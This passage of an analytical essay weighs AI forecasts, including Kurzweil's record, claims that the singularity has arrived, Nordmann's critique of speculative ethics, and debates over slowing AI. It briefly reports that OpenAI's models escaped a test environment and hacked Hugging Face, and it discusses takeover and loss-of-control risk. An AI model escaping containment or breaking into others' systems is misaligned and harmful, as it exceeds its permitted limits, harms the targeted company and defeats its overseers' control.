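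Armstrong wanted a more impartial score. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, each working through the list in a different random order. A separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia rated the predictions more harshly. Years later, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot reports their ratings.

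| Who judged | Year predicted | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

These percentages depend partly on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that cars would use intelligent roads for long journeys, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50%, but a judge who treated the sentence as a single prediction could easily mark it false. Such choices might shift the totals a good deal, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 94% and 42%.

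Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He considered even 30% accuracy far better than chance, because many of the predictions were quite specific. That is plausible, but nobody calculated how many would have come true by chance or asked another forecaster in 1999 to predict the same things.

The ratings also give a rough idea of whether hope distorted the forecasts. For 2019, the volunteers rated highest the predictions that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a political problem, neither of which Kurzweil presumably wanted. They unanimously rejected five predictions, all about lifelike virtual companionship and touch. But it is easier to be right that an old problem will persist than that a new product will catch on. A reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had expected too much of hardware and biology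 and had done much better on software. The errors in biology fit the charge of wishful thinking, since he most wants medicine to advance, but the errors in hardware fit it less well.

Kurzweil's record lends some weight to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, but much less than the score he gives himself suggests. He has at least backed the forecast with a $20,000 bet against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by then, according to IEEE Spectrum.

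### The record of caution

Sceptics and cautious forecasters have also made mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their median answer was 2.3%, and specialists in the relevant fields said 8.6%. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold-medal score.

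The superforecasters gave a gold medal a 2.3% chance. Events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries, so one surprise doesn't prove that they were careless. But the specialists had given a gold medal almost four times that probability, so the result favours their view of AI by that factor. In an online exchange in early 2022, Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Even Yudkowsky thought a gold medal unlikely, but he came closer than the superforecasters, and he wasn't hoping for it.

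Other sceptics have done better. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined claims from both camps. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, thought a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI's early successes would not lead to general intelligence, and the methods of that time did stall. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". AI has improved enormously since then with deep learning at its core, though the models still make things up, as he complained. Huebner and Modis have also had mixed results.

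Brooks's *predictions scorecard* sets a good example of how to track predictions. It lists his dated predictions about self-driving cars and other technologies, and marks errors in one colour if he was too pessimistic and another if he was too optimistic. At the first update he noted that none had yet proved wrong, but a prediction that something won't happen before a certain year looks right until the thing happens. Still, he cannot move the dates, and readers can see which way he erred.

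### "We're now, like, in the singularity"

Company heads have a financial motive, which is more ordinary than a wish for immortality. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he had been waiting for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* adds that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares benefits if investors think it is leading the most important change in history.

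Altman had said something similar in June 2025, before the share sale was close. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes his essay of that month, "The Gentle Singularity": "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In the essay he also predicted that AI would produce new scientific insights in 2026, and the year's mathematical proofs largely bear him out. On the podcast he described progress as an exponential curve with no single turning point, but such a curve can't show that the singularity has begun.

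Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, had declared the singularity a few weeks before Altman, and he did so again on 22 November. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he was replying to a post about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, but did not name a model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

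Commercial interest alone doesn't explain these statements well. The proof that prompted Musk's November post came from Anthropic's model, not his own company's. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, sells the chips that most AI runs on and would gain as much as anyone from excitement about it. Yet The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes the idea very seriously, told Business Insider that AI showed only the "first stirrings" of improving itself. Because today's systems do not keep learning as they work, he compared working with them to working with a brilliant recruit who is on the first day of the job every day.

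The simplest objection, which Marcus makes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, is that none of the company heads had defined "singularity", as far as he knew. He then tried several definitions himself. People can still switch the systems off, so technology has not escaped human control. They have not merged with machines to become much smarter, as Kurzweil expects. And AI does not surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires. Marcus has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks that such a machine ought to manage, and by Marcus's count AI could do no more than two of them.

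Marcus is judging his own bet, and his point about the off switch is too hasty, since being able to stop a system is little use to people who don't notice what it is doing. But he is clearly right on Good's definition, and METR's finding that people still make the most important contributions to training AI supports him. He was kinder to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Marcus called this claim "safer", and it is, partly because Hassabis did not say how far off the singularity was.

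## The charge of irresponsibility

A forecast made in good faith can still do harm if it draws attention away from more urgent problems. Nordmann only touched on this accusation in his 2008 essay, but he had argued it at length in *If and Then* (2007). There he criticised writers on the ethics of nanotechnology for debating immortality, mind-reading machines and global abundance as if all of these were on the way.

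### How an "if" disappears

Nordmann criticised a kind of argument he called the "if-and-then", which begins with a technology that might become possible and ends with a problem that demands attention now. For example, he accepted that if people could ever stop themselves from ageing, they would have to consider whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. But he thought some arguments for life extension turned this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, leaving out the question of whether the research can succeed.

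In his view, charts of accelerating progress make this slide easier. "If present trends continue" is a condition, but a reader who thinks exponential growth is a law of history hears a promise.

Nordmann also objected to a shift in the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal standing because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison seems unfair. Bostrom came close to treating the two possibilities as equally likely, but his conclusion requires much less, since an outcome can deserve some thought at a probability far below one half.

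Nordmann's charge depends on three premises: people have limited moral attention, speculation takes some of it away from present problems, and the imagined future is unlikely.

Nordmann called ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people must not squander on incredible futures. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a report of a talk he gave, describes the waste as an opportunity cost. That cost is plain for one philosopher's afternoon or a newspaper's front page, but less clear for a whole society, because far more people work on the ethics of AI now than in 2007. A philosopher who gave up writing about immortality also might not have turned to electronic tags or deep-brain stimulation, two technologies that Nordmann thought deserved more attention.

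He was only partly right about what was unlikely. Nobody is close to immortality or to the molecular factories that were supposed to bring abundance. But his examples also included the privacy of people whose brains are connected to machines. Implants can now turn attempted speech into words, and in 2024 Colorado extended its privacy law to data from the nervous system. Another example was a proposal to make machines criminally responsible for what they do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so machines that commit something like a crime are no longer hypothetical. But the practical question is what OpenAI should be held responsible for, and debating how to punish a machine would have been poor preparation for answering it.

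Near the end of the paper, Nordmann conceded that some extrapolations are reasonable. He suggested that people could recognise them by checking whether the scenarios "underwrite currently funded research". Very little money went into self-improving AI in 2007. The leading AI companies now pay for it, and METR has tried to measure its effects at one of them, so by Nordmann's own test it has become a proper subject for ethics. (The test is rather generous, since a rich enough company could make any scenario respectable by funding it.)

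### Ethics ahead of technology

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered him in the same journal. In *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008), she argued that a ban on overly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

Nordmann had praised the ethics of reproduction for following "very close on the heels" of new techniques. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* similarly argued that bioethics had an advantage over nanoethics because it dealt with medicine that already existed. The history of in vitro fertilisation better supports Roache. The ethicists Leon Kass and Paul Ramsey published arguments against it in 1971 and 1972, and the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. But they were not very far ahead, because biologists had already fertilised human eggs in the laboratory. The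 case is good evidence for thinking some years in advance, but less so for many decades.

Nordmann's model of responsible foresight was the response to global warming. He wrote that people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, and that nobody called for an ethics of life under water. The Pacific island nation of Tuvalu has since had to plan for losing its land to the sea, and in 2023 it amended its constitution to say that it would remain a state even if that happened. Preparing for this loss has not stopped Tuvalu from pressing other countries to cut their emissions.

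The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. He accepts speculation about future technology as a way to explore ideas, if people make clear how much anyone knows about that future, but he does not count it as applied ethics. Nordmann could probably agree, because he did not object to thought experiments that nobody mistakes for forecasts.

### Preparing for unlikely disasters

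Even if Nordmann was right that a disaster is improbable, it may still deserve attention. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on the public discussion of risk, replies that under a basic principle of risk management, the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

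The usual way to express this is with expected values. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would do an amount of harm H, and that some precaution would remove a fraction f of the risk at a cost C. The precaution is worth taking if

p × f × H > C.

If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill all 8.3 billion people, a precaution that reduced that risk by a hundredth would save 830,000 lives on average. Few programmes against present harms can be expected to save as many.

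A common objection is that this reasoning can justify attention to almost anything, because H can be as large as anyone likes. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so someone could use the same reasoning to argue that preventing an imagined disaster deserves more money than all the world's hospitals.

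This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on tiny probabilities. It is much less of a problem if the risk is 1% or 10%, since people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks. A critic then has to show that the estimate is too high. There is plenty of room to dispute the estimates for AI, because they are personal judgements rather than measured frequencies, but the argument no longer depends on the size of H alone.

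Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, because it might help to stop pandemics, asteroids or climate change. Those benefits do belong in the calculation, but slowing AI down would only postpone them, whereas extinction is permanent. About 62 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. The delay would therefore be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the benefits of AI were smaller, a delay would be easier to justify.

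### From distraction to excuse

Later critics have made the stronger accusation that belief in a transformed future causes harm in the present. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued this in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). Their acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and said they provide much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence. They argued that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, and that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

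An idea's ancestry, like its believers' motives, is weak evidence against it. Gebru and Torres also make a better argument, from engineering. Engineers can test a system built for a definite task, but nobody knows which tests would show that a system meant to do everything is safe. Some of the people they criticise would accept this. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

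Becker's moral criticism, in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, concentrates on the very rich. He says their belief in salvation by technology also makes them money. Expecting a machine to solve everything gives people an excuse to neglect problems that need political action now. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, came close to this reasoning in October 2024, when he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. His argument treats a hoped-for outcome, rather than a feared one, as if it were certain.

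Becker's criticism fits that remark well, but it doesn't fit people who expect superintelligence and want governments to stop it. Their critics more often object to who controls the discussion. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry sets the terms of debate while journalists put dissenting experts in a "sceptics box". ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* focuses instead on who approves the use of a system, who checks its output and who is accountable when it fails.

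### Testing the distraction argument

These critics mostly assume that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

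Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group saw headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

Each participant then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

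| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
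| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without making them consistently less worried about immediate harm. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm went up, though only one of the increases was statistically clear. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them about every risk instead of one risk of each kind. In the third experiment, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

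This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening story makes people forget about bias or lost jobs. But Nordmann's argument is about scarcity. A participant can give both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them. The experiments also measured people's answers just after they had read five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The experiments can't show whether fears of extinction have changed what governments fund or which laws they pass.

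Government actions provide evidence both for and against displacement. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both software that screens job applicants and the largest general-purpose models, so legislators addressed both concerns. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. This is the kind of displacement Nordmann described, though the government cited the risk of crime and attacks on national security, not a coming singularity. A better test would track the whole field over time. *Worldwide AI ethics* sorted 200 sets of guidelines by whether they dealt with current problems, hypothetical future ones or both. Researchers could repeat that exercise every few years or classify budgets the same way.

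### The opposite charge

By the autumn of 2026, many people in the industry were calling it irresponsible to continue as usual. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman said he agreed.

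The calls grew more urgent in November. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself and urged the whole industry to leave its "default path". Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, went further, saying companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to slow down more sharply later. He said that if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, the risk of an AI takeover is comparable to a coin flip.

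Nordmann feared that speculation would leave current technology unexamined. People such as Amodei and Coxon expect an extraordinary future, and for that reason they want current technology examined much more closely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a suspicion that company heads really want relief from the cost of the race. That motive might explain Amodei's call, but it hardly explains Coxon's resignation.

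In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" consisting of three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He doubts all this, but he thinks a responsible sceptic admits how fast AI has improved, doesn't deny abilities that AI already has, and doesn't confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall. Because none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, he says sceptics must accept that the other side may be right and give that possibility real weight in collective decisions.

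Nordmann criticised similar reasoning in Bostrom, who also asked people to take a possibility seriously because nobody could rule it out. Williams has much more evidence, including METR's measurements and the year's mathematical proofs, so his argument is harder to dismiss. His other claim, that believers are right about the direction of change even if they are wrong about its speed and scale, is less useful than it seems, because a government that expects superintelligence in 2027 has very different work to do next year from one that expects it in 2060.

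People also disagree about who meets his standard. Williams names the psychologist Steven Pinker as a responsible sceptic. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and accuses him of doubting at each stage since 2019 that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. If accurate, this is a fair complaint about Pinker's forecasts, but it doesn't address his argument that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

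### Policy when people disagree

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They point out that precautions against one future can make another worse. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be a normal technology, it would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies.

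They saw no sound basis for settling the matter with estimated probabilities. Instead they mainly recommended resilience, which means having many separate defences so that society can limit the damage and recover when something goes wrong. They also favoured measures that help in either future, such as requiring companies to report incidents and protecting employees who reveal dangers. These measures are hard to object to, but resilience depends on having time to learn from small failures before a large one, and a fast intelligence explosion might not allow it. Resilience is therefore less neutral between the two futures than the other measures.

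Zvi Mowshowitz, who is far more worried than they are, also wants plans that still work if the predicted dates are wrong. He writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

Companies can't agree on a slower pace without a way to measure it. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to track improvements in pretraining. This would be simpler than combining many benchmarks into an index, but it would probably miss much of the progress that comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

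The economist Noah Smith doubts that safety depends on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) argues that if one is possible, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he thinks nobody could bring that about. If no explosion comes, AI progressing at its present rate will still surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, which could be just as dangerous.

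Smith's point about steady progress is the more convincing of the two. Five extra years is a long time in a field where METR's time horizons have recently doubled every few months, and Smith's calculation leaves out Christiano's plan to use the time to prepare for a harder stop. But Smith is right that many dangers don't require an explosion. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) discusses the one Smith considers most pressing, that somebody will use AI to design a deadly virus. Checking orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences would make that harder whether AI progress speeds up, holds steady or stalls.
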